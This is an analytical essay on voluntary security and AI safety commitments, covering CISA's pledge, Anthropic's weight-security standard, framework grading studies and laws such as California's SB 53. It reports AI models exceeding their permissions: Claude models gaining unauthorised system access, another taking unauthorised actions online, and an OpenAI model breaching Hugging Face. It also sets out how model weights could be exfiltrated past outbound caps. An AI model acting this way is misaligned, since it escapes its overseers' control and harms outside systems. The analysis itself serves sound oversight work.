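The builder pays for a safer design, while much of the benefit goes to customers who can't easily see it. Google had to train engineers and develop tools that let Rust and C++ work together, and it gave the Rust Foundation $1 million for similar work.

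Google says the switch to Rust now saves it time. Rust changes spend about 25% less time in review than C++ changes, and engineers undo medium and large ones about a quarter as often. Teams weren't randomly assigned a language, so some of the difference may reflect the kind of work they chose to do in Rust. A small company with one old C++ product would also face the costs of switching long before it saw the savings. AI may help with the rewriting. Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* describes using it to rewrite an old C image library in Rust.

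### The Secure by Design pledge

The US government has tried to encourage this kind of investment without requiring it. In May 2024 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) launched the Secure by Design pledge, with 68 software makers as its first signers. They promised a good-faith effort over the following year towards seven goals, the first few of which Security Magazine lists in plain words:

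| Goal | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|
| Get more customers to use multifactor login | The percentage of accounts that use it |
| Reduce default passwords | Whether new products still have them |
| Reduce one or more classes of vulnerability | Yearly counts, and how the company looked for flaws |
| Get more customers to install security patches | The percentage of devices that are up to date |
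| Publish a policy for people who report flaws | The policy itself |
| Publish complete and timely records of flaws | The records, compared with known flaws |
| Give customers better evidence of intrusions | Which logs come with the basic product |

The last goal would have helped the Commerce Department in 2023, when it could not see what intruders had read because it lacked a premium licence.

CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge* states that it is voluntary and not legally binding. Signers decide how to meet each goal and how to demonstrate it, and may start with only some of their products. Companies write their own progress reports. CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* links to these with a disclaimer that the agency does not endorse any company or product.

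Halfway through the first year, Jack Cable, who helped lead the project, told The Record in *CISA's Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress* that it had "exceeded expectations". He may be right, but he was not a neutral judge, and the companies' results can't be combined because they measure different things on different products. By June 2026 the pledge was still voluntary and had 367 signers, according to Bright Defense's *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal*, but that count doesn't show how many met the goals.

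One of the pledge's goals, publishing a policy, works like a checklist item, since a company either has the policy or doesn't. Most of the other goals are measurable changes to the company's products, which is better. But the pledge has nobody assigned to check whether companies meet its goals, as a compliance checklist normally would. Bright Defense, which sells compliance services, suggests that buyers use the list of signers when they review suppliers. A buyer who checks nothing else reduces the pledge's seven goals to whether the supplier signed.

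Reducing a whole class of vulnerability is the goal closest to what Google did with Android. Even with this goal, a company could report progress without improving its design, because the number of known flaws also falls when people stop looking for them. A buyer should ask for several years of counts, how much testing produced them, and what now prevents an engineer from introducing the same flaw again. If the only safeguard is a training course, the flaw will probably return.

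## Anthropic's security standard for model weights

Like signers of the Secure by Design pledge, companies with AI safety frameworks mostly report on their own progress. Anthropic has the oldest framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and has published nine versions of it since September 2023. One of its promises was to protect model weights from theft. In May 2025 Anthropic activated a stronger security standard with more than 100 new controls, but eight days earlier it had narrowed the range of thieves the standard covered. In February 2026 it gave up a broader commitment to pause if its safeguards fell behind.

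### The original promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) required Anthropic to have matching safeguards, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

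The most important threshold in practice was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that crossed it needed ASL-3 safeguards, which included a deployment standard to address jailbreaks and a security standard to address theft. Anthropic needed both because a thief with the weights can run the model on other computers without Anthropic's filters.

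In October 2024, version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy replaced detailed lists of safeguards with a general requirement that Anthropic be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". A company can't meet this requirement by completing a checklist, because it depends on what attackers can do, but Anthropic itself decided what "highly" and "most" meant.

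Anthropic (2026) also lists the ways it fell short of the policy in the first year. One round of evaluations finished three days late. Some evaluations left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as having it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought these lapses posed minimal risk. An auditor would have caught the late evaluations by checking the dates, but leaving out the techniques could have done more harm by making a model look weaker than it was.

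### RAND's five security levels

RAND, an American research organisation, published a scale of attackers in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Each of its security levels describes the strongest attackers that a company could probably stop:

| Level | Attackers | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
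| SL3 | Cybercrime gangs and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking agencies, in routine operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND wrote that no company could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies.

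Anthropic numbers its security levels separately, so ASL-3 is not the same as SL3. The two offer fairly similar protection against outside criminals, but ASL-3 excludes many insiders from the threats it covers.

### What Anthropic activated in May 2025

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had not established that the model needed the safeguards, but could no longer rule out that it did.

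The security standard covers attacks by activists who hack, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, some employees, and state programmes that attack many targets at once with known methods. It does not cover attacks by states that target Anthropic specifically, or by about ten non-state groups with comparable resources. So the group that used forged credentials to get into American officials' email in 2023 would probably not be covered. Anthropic expected testing to confirm that the model would not make such attackers much more dangerous. That may be true of a state that keeps the stolen model to itself, but a state could also pass the model on or have it stolen by others.

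Most of the controls are standard at well-run technology companies. They include hardware security keys, encryption, software that detects intruders, and decoys to lure them. Anthropic also cites its SOC 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001 audits.

Some of the evidence resembles a checklist item. The standard anticipated that 5–10% of employees would work on security, and Anthropic reported 5.2%, "fulfilling this commitment". An auditor could confirm that figure from the payroll but would learn little about whether someone could steal the weights.

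### Which employees count

On 14 May 2025, version 2.2 of the policy removed "sophisticated insiders" from the standard's scope. Until then, the standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a skilled employee working for a foreign intelligence service.

Under the new term, Anthropic counts insiders as sophisticated if they have standing access to systems that process model weights, or can request temporary access. Skill has little to do with it, so a highly skilled hacker in the sales department without such access counts as basic.

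Anthropic called the change a minor revision. Outsiders can't judge whether it was minor without knowing how many employees could request access, and at a company that trains and runs models, that could be a large share of them. The timing is also awkward, because Anthropic made the standard easier to meet just before announcing that it was putting it into effect.

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the company's reasons. The weapons scenario involves large numbers of people with unguarded access to a model, and a jailbreak is more likely than a theft to give them that access. Relatively few employees could steal the weights, so they add little to the risk. The policy also applied ASL-3 security to models that could automate some AI research, but Anthropic's main worry about those models was that they would commit sabotage themselves.

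The point about jailbreaks is reasonable, but the one about numbers isn't very convincing, because one employee is enough to leak the weights. If that employee posts them online, anybody with suitable hardware can use the model without filters, and Anthropic can't take the copies back. Anthropic can, however, patch a jailbreak, which it estimates usually takes days or weeks.

Making these employees "out of scope" means that Anthropic no longer promises to be highly protected against them, though one of its main controls applies directly to them.

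### Approvals, allowlists and a limit on outgoing data

Access to the weights requires two-person approval. An employee has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's permission at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. This is a good control because a thief who takes over one account still needs someone else to agree, but it fails if two employees collude or if approvers stop reading the reasons.

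Anthropic also uses allowlisting, which lets only approved programs run on employees' computers. It claims only that allowlisting and its monitoring software together block "less sophisticated malware". An attacker may still be able to misuse an approved program. For example, the malicious code in LiteLLM was written in Python, and a company that has approved Python needs another way to control which Python code runs.

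Anthropic describes both as best practices adopted from other security-conscious organisations. It considers its limit on outgoing data more unusual. The limit caps how fast data can leave the secure computing environments that hold the weights. A large model's weights take up far more space than most secrets that thieves want, such as passwords, so the cap could delay the theft of a model for days even though it would do nothing to protect a password.

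Anthropic's report gives neither the cap nor the size of its models, so these numbers are illustrative. Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes, or 1.6 × 10^13 bits. At 1 gigabit per second, a thief would need 1.6 × 10^13 ÷ 10^9 = 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours, to copy them. At 10 megabits per second, the theft would take 18.5 days. A thief might first compress the weights fourfold, perhaps by storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16 with some loss of quality, which would cut the 18.5 days to under 5.

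A slow theft is only useful to the defender if somebody notices it. Suppose that Anthropic's staff have a 20% chance of spotting an ongoing theft on any given day. The chance that they spot it before it finishes is then 1 − 0.8^d, where *d* is its length in days:

| Speed | Time to copy 2 terabytes | Chance of noticing in time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 4% |
| 10 megabits per second, compressed | 4.6 days | 64% |
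| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 98% |

The same security team, no more alert than before, goes from almost certain failure to almost certain success.

This is closer to a design guarantee than anything else in the standard. The minimum time follows from arithmetic, and it holds even if the attacker has fooled every employee and taken over much of the network. But it needs several assumptions:

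- **The cap applies to the total.** If a thief can open ten connections at 10 megabits per second each, the compressed weights are gone in about 11 hours.
- **The attacker can't change the cap.** Whatever enforces it has to sit outside the systems that the attacker might control.
- **Nobody carries the weights out.** A 2-terabyte drive fits in a pocket, and a cap on network traffic doesn't affect it.
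- **Somebody acts on the alarm.** At Target, nobody did.
- **The thief can't hide the weights in normal traffic.** Servers that run a model have to send its answers to customers. Suppose they send a million word fragments per second, at 4 bytes each. That is 32 megabits per second of legitimate traffic, which the cap has to allow. A thief who could disguise weights as 1% of it would need about 19 months for the full 2 terabytes, or under five months with compression.

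In May 2025 Anthropic called its caps on outbound data "preliminary". It expected to lower the permitted rate over time until stealing the weights unnoticed would be very difficult. It had therefore started to build a guarantee but did not yet claim to have one. An assessor could test its progress by placing a dummy file the size of the real weights in the secure environment and hiring a skilled team to try to extract it.

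### What the policy did inside the company

Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. He led the rewrite that became version 3, and in February 2026 he published an account of how the old policy had worked. He was defending a change he had pushed for, but he also described several failures he had a part in.

Karnofsky thinks the policy's clearest success was stopping jailbreaks. Filters against weapons questions slow the service down, annoy some customers and need work from many departments, each with other priorities. The policy made resistance to jailbreaks a public goal backed by leadership, so staff who got in its way had to explain themselves. He believes Anthropic would not have achieved the same resistance without the policy, though he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

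Karnofsky is more doubtful about security. The policy led Anthropic to build up its security team faster and to concentrate on a few measures, above all the cap on outgoing data. He considers the cap a pretty good bet, but worries that the company neglected "unsexy" work, the many small improvements that protect against all kinds of attack. Employees also disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought that even a skilled engineer with authorised access should be unable to steal the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others interpreted the standard less strictly, and he thinks Anthropic probably met their version even without the cap.

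If he is right, a company could have complied with the standard without implementing its most original control.

People generally understood the next safety levels to require protection from state-backed thieves, and Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable chance of models reaching the thresholds for these levels within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to have the security ready by then without pausing for perhaps years or slowing down about as much. Concluding that a model had crossed a threshold would therefore have meant telling the company to stop. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models had not crossed one, or that safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions because of this pressure.

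He also warns that employees who consider a rule unreasonable may work hard to comply with its wording and forget its purpose. Anthropic could not choose a lenient laboratory, as vendors of certified products can, but its own assessors had a similar reason to reach the convenient answer.

### Version 3: goals, reports and recommendations

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026, and version 3.4 followed on 8 July. The new policy separates the steps Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its competitors do from those it thinks the whole industry should take. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. It argues that if one careful company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

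For the security of model weights, the gap between the plans and the recommendations is wide:

| If a model can… | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| help people with basic training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep or improve ASL-3 | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| replace the rare experts needed to create new ones | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, for more kinds of use | Security roughly at RAND's SL4 |
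| automate the work of top research teams | Ambitious security research, and central records of AI development that AI checks for threats | Roughly SL4, plus protection from insiders with the highest access, including the chief executive |

Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases. If it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the research threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it must delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can already make that argument, it must delay as needed until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it will often lack the information to know whether such conditions hold.

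Every three to six months, Anthropic must produce a Risk Report that explains how dangerous it thinks its models are and why. The August *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on weight security. The policy requires outside review only if a report covers a model past the research threshold and leaves out information that a reader would need to judge the risk. Anthropic can also seek reviews voluntarily, and METR has reviewed part of the August report. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can demand a review and must approve the reviewers.

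The policy also provides for an outside check about once a year on whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. The check covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so an assessor could confirm that a Risk Report appeared on time without asking whether its conclusions were right.

The other document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists public goals with deadlines, and Anthropic grades itself against them. In the October 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. Karnofsky thought the old policy had crowded out this ordinary work. In the same edition, Anthropic considers it plausible that models could automate top-level research as soon as early 2027, months before that deadline.

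Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) shows how the grading works. One project was to simulate the company's work under extreme security, including isolated networks and matching physical protection. Anthropic moved its first deadline from May to September so that staff could work on ordinary improvements, and said it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. In October it judged that it had "broadly achieved" the goal, though it acknowledged not focusing on physical protection. The grade has some basis, since the first phase strictly required only an inventory of components and a rough analysis of costs and timelines, but a stricter grader could have called the project incomplete.

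A second project produced a prototype that checks whether the model's outputs come from a particular set of weights. Anthropic wants to use it to defend against tampering. The check should also make it harder to smuggle weights out disguised as outputs, because the model would not have produced those outputs.

### Broken promise or honest correction?

Critics say that Anthropic dropped its promise just as it was about to become hard to keep. Many people had understood the policy as a commitment to stop if necessary. Karnofsky points out that the policy always allowed for revision and addressed what might happen if competitors did not make similar commitments, but he accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression it gave.

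In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects that almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models remain. Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety, but he writes that "They decide what is a good argument."

Karnofsky replies that the old commitment was never going to work. He doesn't believe any leading AI company will slow down much on its own because of such a policy, and thinks it is better to admit this than to abandon the promise at the last moment. He expects the company to take the new goals seriously because missing one would embarrass it, annoy its leaders and show up in performance reviews. He also hopes staff will report risks more honestly once a bad result no longer obliges the company to stop.

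That last argument has some force, but it also supports the critics. If Anthropic's staff felt pressure to reach convenient conclusions under the old policy, they will presumably feel some under the new one, because a finding of high risk is still bad for business. That pressure is a good reason to have outsiders assess the risk, which the new policy rarely requires.

The old policy also had an advantage that Karnofsky underrates. When Anthropic could not or would not meet a requirement, it had to rewrite that requirement in public, as it did with the one on insiders. Under version 3, Anthropic can fall short of SL4 without breaking or rewriting the policy, unless one of the two promises to delay applies.

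In practice, Anthropic has been more open since the change. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he was sceptical of the reports at first but was wrong. The August report contained alarming information that Anthropic did not have to disclose.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic also announced a six-week delay to its latest model so that researchers could develop new protections (Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could grow "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes it as a pause in general release, which is less than a pause in development. It is still a costly step. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that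 responsible practices at one company push others to match them. But outsiders can't check whether Anthropic has met the condition for ending the delay, because the condition is its own satisfaction with its progress.

### Security incidents since ASL-3

Anthropic has disclosed several security failures since May 2025. Nobody is known to have taken model weights in the failures described here. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the controls work, because the public doesn't know how many capable thieves have tried.

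Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The incidents happened during tests of the models' hacking abilities, which Anthropic had arranged with the usual safeguards deliberately turned off. The models could reach the internet because an outside firm's test environment was misconfigured. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Claude Mythos 5 had internet access by design and took a series of unauthorised actions online.

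The ASL-3 security controls were designed to prevent theft of the weights, so they did not address either problem. A test environment with no route to the internet would have prevented the three incidents, but only if somebody had set it up correctly. seL4's proofs also assume correct setup. The institute's test had no such barrier, so the outcome depended entirely on the model's behavior.

Anthropic has since tightened its monitoring and test environments, and it now sets requirements that partners must meet before they run unreleased models without these safeguards. In a follow-up letter, the office of US congressman Greg Casar complains that the company did not fully answer questions about the incidents. The office also asks which models and period Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs covered, and whether the three incidents were the only ones.

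The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports on failures that Anthropic disclosed in its August Risk Report. It also describes an access path to several models that stayed open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, the path gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. A security-focused review by ai.rud.is (2026) mentions a filter gap that Anthropic took eleven months to notice, which is probably the one that affected the contractors' chats.

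Two-person approval and a cap on outgoing data can both work as intended without preventing a failure like this, because the weights never move. Yet the main reason for protecting the weights was to stop people from using a dangerous model without filters. When Anthropic narrowed the standard in 2025, it argued that such access was more likely to come from a jailbreak than from theft, but in this case it required neither.

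## Company safety frameworks and the laws that enforce them

Anthropic's policy is one of twelve AI safety frameworks that companies had published by the end of 2025. Researchers graded all twelve against practices from industries such as aviation. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Companies first wrote these frameworks voluntarily, but California can now fine a large developer for violating its own framework, and New York and the European Union have related rules. The fines give companies a reason to keep their commitments, but also to choose commitments that are hard to break.

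### How researchers graded the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in high-risk industries. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance. For each company and criterion, the researchers chose one of seven scores, from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. Wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than "we will". Two more researchers reviewed the scores, and the team published its reasoning for all 780 scores.

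OpenAI came just behind Anthropic with 33%. G42, a company based in the United Arab Emirates, came third with 24%, and Cohere came last with 8%. SaferAI, which conducted the study, discloses that it had helped write G42's framework.

The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best passage on every criterion from whichever company had written it. That imaginary framework would get 54%:

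| Part of the framework | Median score | Best passages combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |

Governance is probably the area where AI companies can do best, because banks, airlines and nuclear operators worked out long ago how to run risk committees and internal audits. AI companies can copy these practices, and a few have. G42 has a risk committee of senior managers. OpenAI has a board committee that can review safety decisions, and the board itself can reverse them.

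Companies have less to copy when analyzing AI risks than when designing security measures such as encrypting model weights, where they could borrow from ordinary information security. The best overall score for security measures was 74%, compared with 40% for safeguards against misuse. No company scored above 10% for setting a measurable limit on how often its safeguards against misuse may fail, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%.

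Some of the gap between 18% and 54% arises automatically from combining the companies' best scores. If each of twelve companies covered a random 10% of the criteria well, the chance that at least one covered a given criterion would be 1 − 0.9^12, or 72%, so the combined framework would look excellent even though every real one was poor. The combined framework does show that at least one company was willing to put each of its promises in writing. But 16 of the 65 top scores came from outside the five leading developers, and a company with weaker models may find it easy to promise precautions that it doesn't expect to need soon.

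### What the grades leave out

The researchers graded what companies wrote, so a company could score well for defining a danger threshold even if it set the threshold so high that no model would cross it in time. It could also score well for promising outside audits and then hire an incompetent auditor.

Companies' behaviour can also differ from their frameworks. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that normally contains them. Meta scored 21% in the study and Google DeepMind 20%, but AI Lab Watch, which also considers what companies do outside their frameworks, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

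Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on subjects such as red-teaming and the security of unreleased model weights. An earlier study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), scored the companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the text of the commitments. A company got a "yes" only if the researchers found enough evidence in its own public documents by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, the last to sign, scored lowest, at 13%.

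Companies scored an average of only 17% on the commitment to secure model weights, which had three indicators: security practices for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on who could access the weights. Sixteen companies and three indicators make 48 answers, so about eight were "yes", and eleven companies had no "yes" answers.

The score mostly measures disclosure, so it does not establish that eleven companies left their weights unprotected. They had not promised to publish this information, a company may have good reasons to keep its defences secret, and some of the eleven hardly develop models. Even a "yes" may mean only that a company published a description of its insider programme, which might never have caught anyone. But the White House had set up no other way to check, so the public had to take most of these companies at their word.

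### What OpenAI and Google promise

Like the newer security standards for AI, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, contain promises about documents, processes and properties.

OpenAI sets two thresholds for dangerous abilities. In biology, for example, a model reaches "High" if it can meaningfully help someone with basic training create a known biological threat. It reaches "Critical" if it can help an expert develop a new, highly dangerous threat, or if, with the right equipment, it can do all the work itself. Google calls its main thresholds critical capability levels.

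| Company | Promise | Kind | What an auditor would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Describe the planned safeguards in a Safeguards Report | Document | Whether the report exists and covers the listed topics |
| OpenAI | Run automated evaluations on every covered model before deployment | Process | Dates and test records |
| OpenAI | Have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before deploying a High model | Property | Whether the safeguards hold, with no agreed pass mark |
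| Google | Write a safety case, an argument that the risk is acceptable, for a model at a critical level | Document | Whether it exists and who reviewed it |
| Google | Release a model at a critical level only after "the appropriate governance function" accepts the remaining risk | Process | The record of the decision |
| Google | Protect a model at a critical level from thieves, including insiders and well-resourced criminals | Property | Whether a skilled team can steal a dummy file |

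Only two of these six promises concern what an attacker could do, and both leave the company a lot of discretion. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted online, objects that OpenAI mostly does not state how sure it must be that its safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment." Google only recommends its security levels. It may accept a lower level if it judges the security adequate for another reason, or decides that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

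OpenAI's framework does include the idea of a design guarantee. It lists five arguments the company might use to show that a misaligned model, one that pursues harmful aims of its own, is safe. One argument is that the model can't cause harm because the system around it denies it the necessary permissions and output channels. An engineer could test that much more directly than another claim on the list, that the model "consistently applies human values". But OpenAI offers these arguments as examples and does not commit to any particular one.

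### Safeguards that depend on competitors

Both companies may take other developers' actions into account. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and conclude that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to show that they are.

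Google has more freedom. When deciding whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, it may consider whether similarly capable public models have weaker safeguards. It may also treat its protection of model weights as adequate if that protection matches the protection of comparable models. These clauses don't require Google to announce that it has relied on a competitor's lower standard.

The case for such clauses is that a safeguard does little good if people can easily avoid it. Suppose three companies each block 99% of requests for help with weapons, and a fourth releases an equally capable model that blocks 50%. Determined users will go to the fourth, so strict filters at the other three cost money and annoy honest customers for little benefit. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has also noted that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage.

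But this lets the least careful company set the standard for everybody. If the other three companies all drop to just over 50%, a user who fails with one model has three more to try. If the fourth company then withdraws its model, the other three models remain weakly protected until their makers restore the old filters. OpenAI's conditions reduce this problem, especially the duty to announce the change, because the public and regulators could then object. Under Google's clauses, outsiders might never learn that a standard had been lowered.

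### Three laws that use the frameworks

*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains the main rules to staff at AI companies. California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations. Its strictest duties apply to those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 operations. New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53 but requires more detailed frameworks and faster reports.

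| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: code of practice, safety and security chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement due from August 2026 |
| Companies must write | A public framework covering risk assessment, work with third parties and the security of weights | A similar framework in more detail | A framework for the EU's AI Office, and a report on each model |
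| Companies must do | Follow their framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Much the same, but report incidents within 72 hours | Evaluate models, usually with outside evaluators too, meet a security goal and report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days |
| Who can check | The Office of Emergency Services receives reports, and the attorney general can sue | An office in the Department of Financial Services, and the attorney general can sue | The AI Office can request information and access to models |
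| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Signing the EU code is voluntary, but companies must still obey the AI Act behind it. A company that declines to sign, as Meta did, must show the Commission in some other way that it complies with the Act. The fines in the last column are for breaking the Act.

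The code also gives companies less freedom in how they word their commitments. A signatory chooses its security goal, but the goal must cover insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. Anthropic's own policy partly excluded insiders in 2025, which the code would not allow. The code counts a model that tries to copy itself out of the company as an insider. It also recommends that evaluators get at least 20 business days with a model before release, and access to a version with few safeguards if this is compatible with security.

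Under SB 53, the state depends heavily on what companies tell it. Besides incident reports, large developers send the Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of how they assess catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. Employees can also tell the state things outsiders can't see, such as whether their company skipped an evaluation they were supposed to run. California protects employees based in the state from retaliation if they have reasonable cause to believe their employer broke the law and report it to the government.

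### A company that writes its own rules

California fines large developers for breaking their own frameworks, so a framework's wording matters far more than it used to. Suppose one company promises that at most 1% of jailbreak attempts in a particular test will succeed, and another promises to "sufficiently minimize" misuse. If both measure a rate of 2%, the first has broken a legally binding promise and the second probably hasn't. A lawyer reviewing the two promises would therefore prefer the vague one.

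A company can also keep its more ambitious promises in a separate document. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, alongside its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI designates the new framework under SB 53 and also uses it as its public summary for the EU code. It designed the framework to meet "the baseline legal requirements" of such laws. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

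The two documents describe the most dangerous level of hacking ability in nearly the same words. If a model reaches that level, the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified suitable safeguards. The legal framework contains no such requirement. In it, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model if the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels", and says it "may" ask outside experts for advice.

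The legal framework is stricter in other respects. It covers incidents in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the Preparedness Framework addresses thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also covers harmful manipulation, which the Preparedness Framework does not. OpenAI must publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days.

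That last duty addresses a problem that Stelling and colleagues documented when they found that xAI and Google DeepMind both loosened their frameworks during 2025 without a clear explanation. xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places. Google DeepMind had named three internal councils that might review its safety decisions, then replaced their names with "appropriate governance function". Both changes came before SB 53 took effect, so both companies were evidently willing to weaken their wording even without the threat of a Californian fine.

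The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is only 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to it, and a far smaller share for the leading ones. Delaying a major model by a week could easily cost more. Bad publicity is probably the stronger deterrent, but it also works best when a promise is clear enough for a journalist to see that the company broke it.

### The case for flexible rules

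A serious defence of vague rules is that nobody yet knows what the precise ones should be. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe the dilemma for lawmakers in *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment think tank. If lawmakers write detailed rules now, they may lock in measures that don't work, but if they wait, a serious accident may happen first. SB 53 is meant to avoid this dilemma by letting companies design their own precautions while requiring them to disclose the evidence, which governments can then check and use to write better rules.

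The US tax authority's rule on regular password changes, which backfired, is one precedent for this worry. If a 2023 law had prescribed particular jailbreak tests, it would probably look just as outdated today. Stelling and colleagues also accept that loose wording can suit a framework a company uses mainly to develop its own methods, but they consider it a bigger problem when outsiders want to hold the company to account.

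The defence is stronger for clauses about method than for clauses about who decides, since a company doesn't need new science to name the committee that can stop a release. Even for methods, a company could pick a precise test, publish the result, and replace the test a year later if it explains why. OpenAI already does something like this for AI that improves itself. One of its measures for the Critical level is whether a typical generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. That threshold may turn out to be badly chosen, but it is specific enough for people to argue about.

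Flexible rules also depend on someone checking compliance. The Carnegie report recommends that California improve its ability to evaluate AI systems and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Several of its contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in the outcome: one joined Anthropic, an adviser joined OpenAI, and another joined the California office that receives the incident reports. These moves show how few people work on these rules across companies and government, though they don't make the report's argument wrong.

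### OpenAI's promise to halt development

There has been little time to enforce these laws. New York's act is not yet in force, and the European Commission was due to gain its enforcement powers only in August 2026. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card in July 2025, before SB 53 applied. But events at OpenAI in 2026 show how hard it can be to tell whether a company has broken its framework.

One of OpenAI's unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Under California's reporting rule, as Kodama and Chen summarise it, critical incidents include deaths or injuries from loss of control, the materialisation of a catastrophic risk, and a model deceptively subverting its developer's controls. A model that breaks into another company's computers without hurting anyone may fit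 none of these. The EU's category of "serious cybersecurity breach", with a five-day deadline, looks like a better match.

The promise to halt development became relevant with a different model, Astra. On 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day, announced isolated test environments, tighter network access, stronger protection of the weights and monitoring of all of Astra's work as an agent. The company paused internal activities that did not yet meet the new requirements and intended to continue other development under them. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first Critical model.

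Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI should "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It is debatable whether a partial pause was enough.

In OpenAI's favour, the clause only requires it to *specify* safeguards, and it published a list within a day. It had also not yet established that Astra was Critical. This is a weaker excuse, because OpenAI says it has treated earlier models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had.

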